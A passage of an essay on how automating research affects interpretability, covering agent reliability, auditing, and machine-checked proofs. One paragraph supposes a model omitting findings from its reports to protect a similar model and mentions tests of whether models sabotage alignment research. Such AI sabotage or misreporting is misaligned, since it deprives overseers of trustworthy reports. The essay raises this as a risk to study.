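Faster research helps theory more than case studies, which were already likely to produce results in time and so have less room to improve. Theory also loses more when interpretability falls behind. Someone who expects AI to accelerate all research equally therefore has no new reason to switch approaches, while someone who expects safety research to lag should favour whichever approach can produce results soon.

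*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, mainly because capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The author spent about a week thinking about the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. But the reasoning also applies within interpretability. AI should speed up work that can be scored automatically sooner than work that depends on a person's judgement, whether the work is descriptive or theoretical.

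OpenAI's measurements fit this pattern. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and hopes it will also work on alignment. In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in writing the code that runs models for users (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). People still choose which questions to study and which results to pursue.

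### Agents that describe networks

Much descriptive work consists of steps that an agent can repeat, such as finding inputs that activate a neuron, proposing a label and testing it with an intervention. DeepMind's team already regards investigations that agents can run as one of the field's real achievements.

No one appears to have published reliability figures for agents that trace circuits in ordinary models, where nobody knows the answer in advance. The closest published measurements come from audits with known answers, where Anthropic's agent found the hidden objective less than half the time, even when its runs were pooled.

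Speed makes reliability more important. Suppose agents test 1,000 hypotheses about a network, of which 100 are true, and their tests confirm 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. They will report 80 real mechanisms and 45 false ones, so 36% of their findings will be wrong. Running a second, independent test with the same error rates on all 125 findings leaves 64 real mechanisms and about 2 false ones. Repeating studies is therefore one of the best uses of research agents. But it only works if the tests don't share a flaw, and a thousand agents that all used the same sparse autoencoder could confirm each other's mistakes.

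Agents could also make it less important for findings to carry over from one network to another. People spent months studying the curve detectors, so it mattered a great deal whether other networks had them. If an agent could do the same work in a day, developers could get a new description of every model before release. This might be AI's largest effect on the case for description, but it would take a lot of computing power. According to Udinmwen, some AI researchers already use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, which few university labs could afford.

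Researchers also have to decide whether to trust the agent. *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes between judging research by its content and judging it by the process that produced it. A model could leave something out of its report to protect a similar model, and a reader would have trouble noticing. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute has tested whether models sabotage alignment research. People can rerun an agent's interventions, but they can't easily check what it did not investigate.

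### Proofs are getting cheaper than definitions

Mathematical proof largely avoids this problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). To accept a proof of this kind, people only have to trust the checker and confirm that the final statement is the one they wanted to prove. They don't have to read every line or trust the AI that helped write it.

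Automation changes the prospects for theory-first work, which has always been short of people who can prove hard theorems. A theorist who used to spend a year on one simplified network might now analyse many, or prove the theorems on modular addition without the assumptions that keep them from applying to the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained. The reliability of such a proof wouldn't depend on the reliability of the model that wrote it.

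But mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years. Neural network theorists often don't have a statement to prove. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and Simon and colleagues still list the definition of a feature as an open problem. Lean can check that a theorem follows from a definition of "feature", but not that the definition captures what researchers need to know about a model.

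Making proofs easier to produce should still help researchers find better definitions. A bad definition often has an absurd consequence that takes months to notice. For example, random sampling satisfies every formal condition in ARC's matching sampling principle. An AI that could search for consequences like this would let theorists discard bad definitions in days. Somebody would still have to recognise that a consequence is absurd, which requires knowing what the definition is for.

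Other parts of the theoretical work don't need a new definition. For example, ARC's challenge to estimate the accuracy of its 432-weight network already has a clear score. METR measured rapid progress on well-specified tasks of this kind, yet the challenge still appears to be unsolved. It isn't clear how much AI labour has gone into it. If a serious automated attempt also failed, missing definitions would no longer be the only explanation for slow progress.
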